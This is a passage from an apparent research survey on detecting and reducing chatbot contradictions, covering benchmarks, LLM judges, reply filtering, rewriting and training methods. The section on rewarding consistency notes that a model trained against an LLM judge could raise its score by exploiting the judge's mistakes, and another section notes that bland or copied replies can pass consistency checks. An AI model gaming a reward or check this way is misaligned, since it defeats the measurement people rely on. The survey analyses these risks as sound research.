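A good prompt can prevent many of these failures, but its effect may not carry over to a finished product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, like those used in commercial products, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one version and in none of 20 with another.

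### Judging a reply and writing one

*CRoW* measures whether a model can recognize an implausible reply, which is a different ability from avoiding one in free conversation. A model may fail to notice that someone has made a reply implausible by changing a few words, yet almost never write such a reply itself, because its own replies tend to follow common patterns. Conversely, GLM-5.1 often recognized that a request made no sense but then wrote a plan for it anyway.

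Measuring the second ability requires conversations in which the chatbot writes its own replies. For *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) generated about 36,000 such conversations in six languages. Language models played the users, each with a persona, a mood and an everyday situation, and eight open models from 2024 played the chatbot. GPT-4.1 then checked every conversation for eight kinds of problem, including lack of common sense.

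The stronger chatbots had the most trouble avoiding false factual claims. The best chatbot made them in 2.7% of its conversations, so it presumably showed a lack of common sense in even fewer. The older chatbots in ABC-Eval typically contradicted common sense two or three times per conversation.

Part of this difference comes from the labelling. ABC-Eval's trained workers checked every response for one kind of error at a time, while GPT-4.1 assessed whole conversations for all eight problems. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso found that leading models don't reliably detect a lack of common sense as judges. But even if GPT-4.1 had caught only one in ten of the affected conversations, the best chatbot's rate would still be below 27%. So obvious commonsense errors had become much rarer in ordinary chat by 2024, unless GPT-4.1 missed nearly all of them or the simulated users were much easier to talk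 to than real ones.

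## Prompting language models to detect all three

A classifier trained on examples can detect only the kind of contradiction that its examples contain. A large language model can work from a written definition instead, so one model can check for self, partner and commonsense contradictions. Finch and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the 1,634 chatbot responses in ABC-Eval that two people had labelled. They used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but this still appears to be the only test that compares a detector with people on all three errors in the same conversations.

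### One error per prompt

Each prompt covered one response and one type of error. It contained the conversation so far, a question, the response, and a definition of the error. For partner contradiction, the question was whether the chatbot said something about the user that contradicted what the user had already shared. ChatGPT had to write out its reasoning before answering yes or no.

Finch and colleagues worded the prompts by trial and error, using the three practice conversations per label that human labellers had trained on. When ChatGPT had to label a whole conversation at once, it often labelled only some of the responses. Adding the examples that human labellers had received made its answers worse. Three conversations per label is a small sample for choosing a prompt, so a better prompt may well exist.

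Prompting ChatGPT cost about $0.02 per conversation for each type of error, compared with $0.29 for a person to label self or partner contradictions and $0.92 for commonsense contradictions.

### Why 89% accuracy is a poor score

The table compares ChatGPT with a second human labeller and, for self-contradiction, with the detector that Nie and colleagues trained on DECODE. Each detector's score is the average of its scores against the two labellers.

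| Error | Labels from | Responses flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | DECODE detector | 215 | 22.8% | 49.1% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
| Self-contradiction | ChatGPT | 250 | 14.6% | 35.9% | 20.7% | 83.0% |
| Self-contradiction | Second human | 101 | – | – | 44.3% | 93.1% |
| Partner contradiction | ChatGPT | 79 | 27.2% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 88.5% |
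| Partner contradiction | Second human | 151 | – | – | 48.8% | 90.5% |
| Commonsense contradiction | ChatGPT | 219 | 43.8% | 29.1% | 34.9% | 78.0% |
| Commonsense contradiction | Second human | 333 | – | – | 55.6% | 81.9% |

ChatGPT failed in different ways on the three types of contradiction. It flagged more than twice as many self-contradictions as people did, but only about 36 of its 250 flags were correct. It flagged only about half as many partner contradictions as people did, and found about 21 of the 151. It found about 97 of the 333 commonsense contradictions.

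As with the DECODE detector, ChatGPT's accuracies of 78% to 89% look respectable only because contradictions are rare. A program that never flagged anything would have been more accurate on all three types of error, with 93.8% for self-contradiction, 90.8% for partner contradiction and 79.6% for commonsense contradiction.

A program that flags nothing would also have beaten the second human's accuracy on self and partner contradictions. If two people each flag 101 responses as self-contradictions but agree on only about 45 of them, they disagree on about 112, while the program disagrees with either person on only 101. Accuracy therefore can't show that a careful human labeller is better than a program that flags nothing.

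F1 can also make a detector look better than it is. A program that flagged every response would get an F1 of about 12% for self-contradiction, 17% for partner contradiction and 34% for commonsense contradiction. ChatGPT scored barely higher than this on the last two. Still, 44% of its commonsense flags were right, compared with 20% for flags placed at random.

Krippendorff's alpha accounts for both problems. By this measure, ChatGPT's agreement with people was 0.11 on self-contradiction, 0.12 on partner contradiction and 0.22 on commonsense contradiction. These values were calculated from the published F1 scores, as the human labellers' were. The DECODE detector reached 0.24 on self-contradiction, and agreement between people was 0.41 to 0.44 on all three types.

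### What disagreement between people does to the scores

The second human's F1 is not the highest score a detector could get. Suppose every response either is or isn't a contradiction, and each labeller flags the right number of responses but only a share *r* of those flags is correct. If the labellers make their mistakes independently, both will flag about *r*² of the real contradictions, so

F1 between two labellers ≈ *r*²

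F1 of a perfect detector against one labeller = *r*

For self-contradiction, *r* is the square root of 0.443, or about 67%. A perfect detector would therefore score only 67%, and about a third of its flags would look wrong. The score would be 70% for partner contradiction and 75% for commonsense contradiction.

ChatGPT scored so far below these figures that noisy labels can't be the main reason. But a detector with an F1 of 55% on self-contradiction would be hard to judge, because it would agree with individual labellers more than they agree with each other.

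The calculation also assumes that each case has a right answer. When people disagree because their standards differ, a detector's answer can match only some of their labels. Taking the majority label from several labellers would reduce careless mistakes, but in these cases it would only show which standard more of the labellers hold.

### What ChatGPT got wrong

For each of nine ABC-Eval labels, Finch and colleagues examined 40 disagreements between ChatGPT and people and sorted them by the mistake in ChatGPT's written reasoning. They give the share of each kind of mistake only for all nine labels together, so the last column below is an inference from the kind of mistake and the examples.

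| Mistake | Share of all disagreements | Contradiction it probably affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges ordinary human experience | 23% | Commonsense |
| Forgets something said earlier | 14% | Partner |
| Stretches the definition of the error | 14% | Commonsense |
| Credits a statement to the wrong speaker | 4% | Self and partner |
| Misjudges whether two things can both be true | 4% | Self |

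The case of the user with a younger brother is an example of forgotten history. When the chatbot asked whether the user was older than the brother, ChatGPT reasoned that nobody had shared this information yet. ChatGPT was checking for redundancy here, but the same lapse would hide partner contradictions and would help explain why it found only 14% of them.

In another conversation, a user says that life is beginning to open up again after the coronavirus, and the chatbot asks how long it will take for the pandemic to be over. ChatGPT wrongly attributed the user's remark to the chatbot and concluded that the chatbot had contradicted itself. Such a mistake creates a false self-contradiction, and it can also hide a real partner contradiction because the detector no longer connects the statement with the user. Wrong attribution accounts for only 4% of the disagreements, but its share is probably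 higher for self and partner contradictions, because most of the other labels depend less on who said what.

ChatGPT also accepted the chatbot's praise for a singer's album, even though the chatbot had just said it didn't know the singer. Finch and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of which experiences can go together. But ChatGPT's explanation never mentions that the chatbot didn't know the singer, so it may have overlooked that statement. Either mistake would make a detector miss self-contradictions.

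Gaps in everyday knowledge were the most common problem. For example, when the chatbot told someone with no trip planned to have a wonderful trip, ChatGPT called this a common response even to people who haven't planned one.

These categories are less certain than the percentages make them seem. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict, and in about 2% of the disagreements the reasoning contradicted the verdict. Some of the verdicts counted as ChatGPT's mistakes may also have been defensible, given how often the two human labellers disagreed.

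### Comparing the response with one turn at a time

Finch and colleagues suspected that a full conversation gives the model too much to attend to. To detect self-contradiction, partner contradiction and redundancy, they proposed turn pairing, which compares the response with each earlier part of the conversation separately. They didn't test it, but their examples suggest where it would work.

The question about the brother would become easy, because the prompt would contain little besides that question and the user's remark about a younger brother. Pairing should also make the model less likely to confuse the speakers, as long as each message keeps its speaker's name.

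The album example would still be difficult, because only the user's message between the chatbot's two remarks shows whose album it is. A model that compares just those two remarks would have to have learned this already. False alarms would also add up, as with Nie and colleagues' pairwise detector, because checking the last reply in a 30-message conversation takes 29 comparisons.

Their other proposal, to show the model only the last few turns, suits labels such as irrelevance. But the model would miss any self or partner contradiction that involves a statement made before those turns.

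Adding the full conversation helped every model in *VISTA*, so it may be better to shorten the history without cutting it into pairs. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* tried this with a small model trained to find conflicts between a user's own requests. The model did best when the history kept only the beginning and end of each assistant response, with an F1 of 81.0%, compared with 78.4% when it included complete responses and 78.5% when it left them out.

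### Grouping errors, including new ones

A prompted model looks for the errors its instructions describe, but new kinds of error can appear when developers update a chatbot or people begin using it differently. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* introduces SEEED, a system meant to recognize known errors and group unfamiliar ones so that it can name them.

SEEED first has a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, summarize the conversation in at most 250 characters, with emphasis on any error in the last response. Two smaller neural networks turn the conversation and the summary into lists of numbers, which SEEED combines into one. Conversations with the same kind of error should end up with similar lists. Training encourages this by minimizing

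*L* = *αC* + *N*

where *C* is the penalty for choosing the wrong known error type, *N* is the penalty for placing a conversation closer to other types than to its own, and *α* sets the weight of *C*. For *N*, training concentrates on difficult examples, such as conversations that the system has put in the wrong group.

A soft clustering algorithm then groups the conversations, so each one can belong partly to several groups. For example, the question about the brother might have a weight of 0.6 for partner contradiction and 0.4 for redundancy, but SEEED reports only one type. If a group doesn't match a known type, Llama reads up to ten of its conversations and writes a name and definition for it.

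To test SEEED, the researchers left some error types out of its training. GPT-4o, the comparison model, received definitions of every type but examples of only the types SEEED had trained on. The table shows how often each system chose the right type. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Test data | Share of types withheld | Known types, GPT-4o | Known types, SEEED | Withheld types, GPT-4o | Withheld types, SEEED |
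|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | 25% | 47% | 46% | 25% | 68% |
| ABC-Eval | 50% | 28% | 67% | 42% | 62% |
| ABC-Eval | 75% | 32% | 75% | 49% | 50% |
| *Soda-Eval* | 25% | 33% | 41% | 0% | 39% |
| *Soda-Eval* | 50% | 28% | 49% | 19% | 30% |
| *Soda-Eval* | 75% | 19% | 61% | 31% | 32% |

SEEED was usually better than GPT-4o, though its lead on withheld types almost disappeared when they were the majority. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-4o was given definitions of the withheld types, while SEEED was trained on many more examples of the known types and had to be given the total number of types in advance.

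SEEED's results for single contradiction types on ABC-Eval are too uncertain to use because the test set has so few examples of each. When the researchers withheld partner contradiction, SEEED's 100% accuracy came from a single test case, which a random guess among nine types would get right one time in nine. SEEED correctly classified one of the two self-contradictions and five of the eight commonsense contradictions.

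*Soda-Eval* provides more evidence, with 1,900 test conversations, although GPT-4 wrote the labels. Its coherence error type includes self and partner contradictions. When this type and the commonsense type were among those withheld, SEEED recognized only 18% of the coherence errors and 14% of the commonsense errors, which is slightly better than guessing and far below the perfect score on one example.

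The tests didn't require either system to detect whether a response was faulty, because every conversation ended with an error. SEEED could help developers sort responses that people or another detector have already flagged, but these scores don't show how many error-free responses it would flag.

### Several agents that compare their labels

Another way to improve prompting is to give each kind of conflict to a separate agent, a copy of the model with its own instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Improving Consistency Identification in Task-oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration*, using Qin and colleagues' benchmark for booking and information systems. They assigned one agent to each of the benchmark's three labels, which cover conflicts with the request, the conversation and the database.

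Each agent first labels the response on its own, then labels it again in a second round after seeing some of the first-round labels. The agents exchange only labels, not reasons. The table shows results with GPT-4o for three patterns of exchange.

| Method | F1 for conflicts with the conversation | All three labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, no exchange | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| Every agent sees all three labels | 55.0% | 51.2% |
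| Every agent sees one other agent's label | 58.2% | 55.6% |
| The conversation agent sees both other agents' labels | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Best trained classifier | 62.4% | 59.2% |

The conversation agent did better when given the other agents' labels but worse when given its own earlier label. The same was true of the three other models in this comparison. The agent may be too likely to repeat its earlier label when given it.

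It is less obvious why a bare label from another agent should help. In one example, the response conflicts with the request and the database but not with the earlier conversation. The conversation agent at first reports a conflict, then withdraws it after receiving the other labels. Perhaps the model can detect that a response is wrong but can't reliably tell which kind of error it contains. A label showing that another agent has already reported a database conflict would then make the model less likely to report the same fault as a conflict with the conversation.

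Wang and colleagues' method has a higher F1 than the best trained classifier for all three kinds of conflict, but the classifier is slightly better at getting all three labels right, so the method does not "comprehensively" surpass it, as they say it does. The method has the advantage of needing no training data. Its gains depend on the model. With GPT-3.5, the best exchange raised the share of fully correct answers only from 40.6% to 41.8%, while human experts get 93.2% right.

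These agents don't correspond to self, partner and commonsense contradictions. Agents for those three errors might help each other in the same way, since the definitions of the errors overlap, but the commonsense agent would have to check general knowledge rather than a database.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

LLM judges do best when the texts are short and people agree on the answer. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* tested candidate judges on sentence pairs for which at least 80% of annotators had chosen the same label. Without extended reasoning, three versions of GPT-5.6 matched that label 92% to 93% of the time. The test excluded pairs that annotators disagreed on more, but a detector for real conversations would have to handle such cases.

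Older results on less selectively chosen material were much lower. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo judged whether different assessments of the same statement contradicted each other. It agreed with human labels 68% of the time, even though the researchers had dropped the cases that people found uncertain. Asking for a score from 0 to 10, or allowing the answer "unsure", made almost no difference.

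A language model judge can appear as reliable as a person and still make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disagreed with it. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But when both people chose the same one of four outcomes, the judge agreed with them only 44.9% of the time. This is surprising, because cases on which people agree should be easier.

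When the researchers reduced the four outcomes to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the two people 85.2% of the time. It could usually tell that a claim had changed, but not exactly how. A detector needs those finer distinctions to separate an open revision from a contradiction.

Judges also report conflicts that aren't there. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 compare a person's account of what the speakers in a dialogue believed with a reference account. In a manual check of one dialogue, 98 of the 187 discrepancies the model reported (52%) were correct. The discrepancies included omissions and unsupported beliefs as well as contradictions, so 52% isn't the precision for contradictions alone.

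Reasoning models are clearly better at detecting contradictions that depend on several statements together. For example, "A is west of B", "B is west of C" and "C is west of A" can't all be true, although any two of them can be. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 contradictory sets of relations in a fictional geography. The models could either infer how two objects were related or point out the inconsistency.

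| Model | Contradictory sets it recognized |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% |

For such contradictions, reasoning over the whole conversation may work better than comparing pairs. But every set in the test was contradictory, so a model could have scored 100% by labelling every set that way. The relations were also stated explicitly, whereas people in conversation leave much unsaid.

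A judge can also miss confusion about who is speaking. For *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check each message from the simulated users as it was written. GPT-4.1, a stronger and more expensive judge, later found that the user had started to act as the chatbot in 4.7% of the 38,400 conversations, or about 1,800. Gemini had missed these cases, and nobody reports how many both judges missed.

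### Current models and the original labels

No published study appears to have tested a current model on the 1,634 responses. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* tested GPT-4o on ABC-Eval, but only on responses with errors, so its results can't be compared with ChatGPT's precision or recall. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 89% as a plain judge in *VISTA*, but on a balanced collection of self-contradictions that doesn't test detection of partner or commonsense contradictions.

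*MEDAL* is the closest thing to a newer test. Mendonça and colleagues had language professionals label 600 of its conversations using categories adapted from ABC-Eval, then compared several LLM judges with the professionals. Reasoning models consistently did better than other models, but people did better than both, especially on common sense and empathy.

The results can't be used directly to update the three scores from 2023. *MEDAL* labels self-contradictions "incoherent", along with statements that don't follow from the conversation, and has no separate label for partner contradictions. Its labels also apply to whole conversations, and the researchers deliberately balanced the kinds of error.

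Cost is hardly an obstacle to repeating the original test. ChatGPT's verdicts on all three contradictions in the 108 conversations cost about $6.50.

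## Using detectors to choose, repair and train responses

Developers can use a detector to choose among candidate replies before a chatbot sends one, to repair a contradiction after it occurs, or to train the model to avoid contradictions. Studies report large gains from all three uses, but the largest come from studies that also used a detector to count the remaining contradictions.

### Choosing the least contradictory reply

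A language model can write many replies to the same message, and some may be consistent even if the first is not. Nie and colleagues had a version of BlenderBot generate several replies and used their pairwise detector, trained on DECODE, to filter out those that looked contradictory.

Two methods generated the candidate replies. Beam search builds replies word by word and keeps the ten most probable versions. Top-k sampling draws each word at random from the 40 most probable, so its candidates differ more. Three people then checked the chosen replies.

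| Method | Contradictory, according to people | Contradictory, according to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Beam search with the detector as a filter | 32.0% | 22.7% |
| Top-k sampling | 31.8% | 29.0% |
| Top-k sampling with the detector as a filter | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| Most probable of 20 samples, no filter | 29.0% | 29.6% |

The rates are high because BlenderBot had originally contradicted itself at half of the points the researchers selected. Human judges found that the filter removed about a sixth of the contradictions with beam search and a fifth with top-k sampling. Part of the gain with top-k sampling may not require a detector, since taking the most probable of 20 samples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 29.0%, almost half the filter's reduction.

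With beam search, the filter often had no better candidate to choose, because the candidates were mostly rewordings of each other. If one contradicted an earlier statement, the others usually did too.

### Why the detector's count fell so much further

With top-k sampling, the detector flagged 1.1% of the filtered replies as contradictory, but people found contradictions in 25.6%. The filter rejects candidates the detector flags, so most of the remaining contradictions are ones it misses. The detector's own count therefore mainly measures how often it flagged every candidate. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the automatic figures too optimistic.

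The two human counts allow a rough estimate of how much the detector missed. Before filtering, it left 71% of the top-k replies unflagged. Suppose the filter picks replies that are typical of this unflagged group, so that 25.6% of the group are contradictory:

unflagged contradictions = 0.71 × 25.6% ≈ 18.2% of all replies

share of contradictions missed = 18.2 / 31.8 ≈ 57%

By this estimate, the detector detected about 43% of BlenderBot's contradictions, compared with 74% of those in the full conversations with many chatbots. The estimate is rough because contradictions are more likely in some conversations than in others.

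Among the filtered replies, the detector could have found at most about 4% of the contradictions (1.1 of every 25.6). A detector's recall on ordinary replies is therefore a poor guide to its recall on replies it helped choose. Measuring the improvement requires human judges, or at least a second detector that makes different mistakes.

### The filtered chatbot in free conversation

Blender-Decode, one of the four chatbots in ABC-Eval, uses this filter. Finch and colleagues found consistency problems in all four. They give each chatbot's error rates only in a chart, but their significance tests limit how much Blender-Decode's rates could have differed from the others'.

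Each chatbot appears in three of the six pairs compared. The table shows what the number of significant differences implies about Blender-Decode's three comparisons.

| Error | Pairs with a significant difference | What this implies for Blender-Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 5 of 6 | It differed from at least two of the other chatbots |
| Partner contradiction | 1 of 6 | It did not differ significantly from at least two of them |
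| Commonsense contradiction | 2 of 6 | It did not differ significantly from at least one of them |

These counts don't show which chatbot in a pair did better. Even a clearly lower rate for Blender-Decode would not show that the filter worked, because none of the other three chatbots is Blender-Decode without its filter. So the best evidence for the filter is still the human check by Nie and colleagues, which covered only self-contradiction in single replies.

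### Rewriting a contradiction

A system can try to correct a contradictory reply instead of discarding it. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to detect and explain contradictions, then gave its explanations to a second model that rewrote the dialogue.

A contradiction can be repaired with a direct edit, which usually changes the later statement to fit the earlier one, or a joint edit, which changes both and possibly the messages between them. Only the direct edit suits a live conversation, because the user has already read the earlier message. A joint edit could still help clean up training data.

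The training and test data contain 12,387 short dialogues. ChatGPT wrote the 6,130 contradictory ones, each with an explanation, and the rest came from two existing collections that Wen and colleagues assumed to be free of contradictions. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a small open model, raised its detection accuracy on the test data from 63.8% to 97.4%. The share of its explanations rated adequate, based on an automatic comparison with the reference explanations, rose from 11% to 87%. Before fine-tuning, the model could apparently often detect a contradiction but not explain it adequately.

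The fine-tuned Mistral then counted the contradictions before and after rewriting. It flagged 49.3% of the original dialogues.

| Model that rewrote the dialogues | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and given an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 10.3% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.7% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2% | 7.1% | 4.5% |

Simply asking a model to rewrite the dialogue accounted for most of the reduction. Fine-tuning lowered the rate by about three more points, and the explanation lowered it by one to three.

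The detector's count is less circular here than in the filtering experiment, because the rewriting model doesn't try 40 versions until one passes. But all the contradictory examples the detector learned from came from ChatGPT, so it may partly have learned to tell ChatGPT's dialogues from those in the two older collections. A rewrite could then pass because it sounds less like ChatGPT. Style probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because a rewritten dialogue would normally keep much of ChatGPT's text.

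Wen and colleagues consider the full procedure resource-intensive for real conversations. It also has the usual risk of false alarms, since a model told to remove a contradiction that isn't there may spoil a good reply.

### Asking the other speaker to clarify

A chatbot cannot rewrite an inconsistent statement that the user has made. *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, a dataset built for this case, with 27,180 Chinese dialogues from social media and conversations about the news.

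For each dialogue, an annotator wrote a message that contradicts something the same speaker said earlier, explained the contradiction, and wrote a question the other speaker could ask to clear it up. Annotators could not simply negate the earlier statement. For example, if a speaker said they went to the supermarket yesterday, the new message could say they have stayed at home for four days. The other speaker could then ask, "So were you home yesterday or did you go to the supermarket?"

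Zhang and colleagues tested how well models write such questions. They checked 100 questions based only on the two conflicting messages and 100 based on the whole dialogue. They trained BART, a small model, on CIDER, and gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 instructions and one example.

| Model | Successful questions, two messages | Successful questions, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 56 | 36 |
| BART, given a human-written explanation | 91 | 82 |
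| ChatGPT | 76 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 79 |

Identifying the conflict seems to be most of the task, since an explanation of it more than doubled BART's success with whole dialogues. Without the explanation, BART often asked about the wrong thing. In one case, a user wanted coffee because they were sleepy, then suggested Chinese tea, and BART asked whether they were sleepy.

BART's questions scored higher than GPT-4's on automatic measures of overlap with the annotators' wording, but far more of GPT-4's questions succeeded. The scores were misleading because there are many good ways to ask the same thing.

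Each dialogue contained a contradiction, and the models did not have to detect whether one was present. When GPT-4 had to do so for whole dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction, its recall was 82.1% and its precision 68.8%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 37% of the consistent dialogues. At those rates, if 5% of users' messages were inconsistent, only about one in ten of its clarifying questions would address a real contradiction. A newer detector might do much better, but a chatbot that kept asking people what they meant would quickly annoy them.

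### Training a model to avoid contradictory sentences

Ordinary training makes a language model more likely to write what people wrote. Unlikelihood training adds examples of what the model should not write. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to contradictions, using the labelled sentence pairs in Dialogue NLI. Entailing and neutral pairs were the good examples, and contradictory pairs were the bad ones.

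Let *x* be the conversation so far and *y*ₜ the word at position *t* of an example reply. Training minimizes

*L* = *L*₊ + *αL*₋

*L*₊ = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier words), summed over the good replies

*L*₋ = −Σ log(1 − *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier words)), summed over the bad replies

where *p* is the model's probability for the word and *α* sets the weight of the bad examples. Suppose the chatbot has said that it never owned a pet, and a bad reply begins "My old dog". If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 after "My old", the penalty for that word is −log(0.2), or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.1 it is only about 0.11. Training therefore pushes hardest against contradictory words that the model is confident about. It also penalizes harmless words such as "my", but good replies contain those words too and push their probabilities back up.

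Li and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. A perplexity of 12.5 corresponds to an average probability of 1 in 12.5 per word. They also tested how often the model assigned a higher probability to a neutral reply than to a contradictory one.

| Measure | Single earlier sentence, before | Single earlier sentence, after | Full conversation, before | Full conversation, after |
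|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictory replies | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Neutral reply preferred | 18% | 78% | 37% | 70% |
| Perplexity of ordinary chat | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

Before this training, the model usually treated the contradictory reply as more likely, probably because such replies repeat many words from the earlier sentence. For example, after a speaker said they don't like running, "I love running" had a lower perplexity (25.5) than "I despise running" (29.9). After training, the perplexity of "I love running" rose to 226.9 and that of "I despise running" fell to 9.4. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary chat.

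The effect was much weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions less than doubled. The test sentences also came from the same labelling rules as the training data, which mainly cover personal facts. Most importantly, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of given sentences rather than what the model writes. A chatbot that has learned to avoid one contradictory sentence might express the same idea in other words. Nie and colleagues also point out that the study reports no contradiction rates for generated replies.

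### Rewarding consistency

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a model on its own replies. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model plays a chat partner, a student or a patient seeking counselling. A larger Llama model judges each reply and gives a reward for consistency, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

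The paper defines three measures. *J* is 1 if the judge finds two texts consistent and 0 if it doesn't, *P* is the description of the role, and *r*₁ to *r*_T are the model's *T* replies:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the average of *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ) over all replies. It measures how many replies fit the role.
- Line-to-line consistency is the average, from the second reply on, of the lowest *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ) over all earlier replies *r*ᵢ. A reply counts as consistent only if it fits every earlier one.
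- Q&A consistency is the share of correct answers when the model has to answer questions about its role at each point in the conversation.

If one of ten replies contradicts an earlier one, line-to-line consistency is 8/9, or 0.89. This measure is the closest to self-contradiction, but the researchers used prompt-to-line consistency for training and in their main results.

| Role | Prompt-to-line consistency before training | Line-to-line consistency before training | Reported gain in prompt-to-line consistency |
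|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.99 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.80 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.68 | 37.6% |

The gains must be relative to the original scores, since adding 58.5 percentage points to 0.62 would give a score above 1. If the chat partner started at 0.62, it would have reached about 0.98, so the share of replies that conflict with its role would have fallen from 38% to about 2%.

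This is a large improvement in keeping to a role, but not necessarily in avoiding self-contradiction. The chat partner rarely contradicted its own earlier messages even before training. In one conversation, it is supposed to play a man from Wisconsin who works at a brewery, but it says it grew up in the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. It then builds on this invented life for several turns, contradicting its role but not its earlier replies.

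The same judge supplied both the reward and the final score, so the model could have raised its score by learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training can exploit them more thoroughly than filtering can, because the model adapts to the judge over many replies. The researchers had people rate ten conversations with trained models and report that the ratings support the improvement. The judge's mistakes therefore probably don't explain the whole gain, but ten conversations are too few to measure how much of it is real.

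### Vague and repetitive replies

A chatbot can avoid contradictions by saying very little. "That sounds nice" conflicts with almost nothing, so a filter that selects the reply with the lowest predicted probability of contradiction may choose it over a more interesting one.

The reward in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* has the same weakness. The judge sees each reply without the conversation and checks it only against the role. In one published example, a model playing a woman from West Virginia thanks the other speaker for sharing her passion for nature, and the judge marks this as consistent. Later, the model copies the other speaker's whole message about parks near Duluth. The judge flags the wrong location, but the measure doesn't penalize the copying. The researchers also noticed that the untrained Llama model was less consistent than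 two other models but wrote more complex replies, which suggests a trade-off between consistency and complexity.

The researchers rewarded consistency with a fixed role to prevent simulated patients from recovering after a single message. They acknowledge that this may also penalize a justified change of mind.

There is some direct evidence that suppressing one fault can increase another. Li and colleagues also used unlikelihood training to reduce copying from the conversation or supplied documents. In conversations based on Wikipedia, the share of copied phrases fell from 44% to 23%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. On their two other datasets, both faults decreased.

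The only hint about whether the DECODE filter makes a chatbot duller comes from a small pilot by Finch and colleagues. Students rated ten conversations with Blender-Decode at 4.1 out of 5 on average, the highest score among six chatbots. The filtered chatbot evidently wasn't very dull, but without ratings for the unfiltered version, we can't tell whether the filter made it duller.

### Effects on partner and commonsense contradictions

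A filter for self-contradiction can miss contradictions of the user or of common sense. In the Biscuit example, it should reject the reply about the chatbot's old dog, but it isn't designed to catch the claims that the user has no pets or that dogs breathe under water.

The effect of filtering out self-contradictions on the other error rates depends on how often the errors occur together. Suppose a chatbot contradicts itself in 6% of replies, its partner in 9% and common sense in 20%, which are the average rates in the ABC-Eval conversations that two people labelled. A perfect filter replaces every self-contradictory reply with a typical reply from the other 94%.

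| Error | Rate before filtering | If it never occurs with self-contradiction | If every self-contradiction also contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner contradiction | 9% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| Commonsense contradiction | 20% | 21.3% | 14.9% |

So even a perfect filter could make the other errors slightly more common or much rarer. A real filter could have a larger effect in either direction, because it favours certain kinds of reply.

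Rewriting can also remove a correct statement and leave the false one in place. If a chatbot says that dogs can breathe under water and later advises the user to keep Biscuit's head above the surface, directly editing the later statement to fit the earlier one would resolve the contradiction by deleting the sensible advice. Li and colleagues suggest also using unlikelihood training against commonsense errors, but they didn't test it.

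None of the studies of filtering, rewriting or training measured all three errors in the same chatbot with and without the method. ABC-Eval measured all three for Blender-Decode but had no unfiltered version for comparison. A proper comparison would also need more than the 100 conversations per chatbot that Finch and colleagues collected for ABC-Eval. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in partner contradictions from 9% to 7% at the 0.05 level would require about 2,900 replies from each version, or roughly 190 conversations of the same length.
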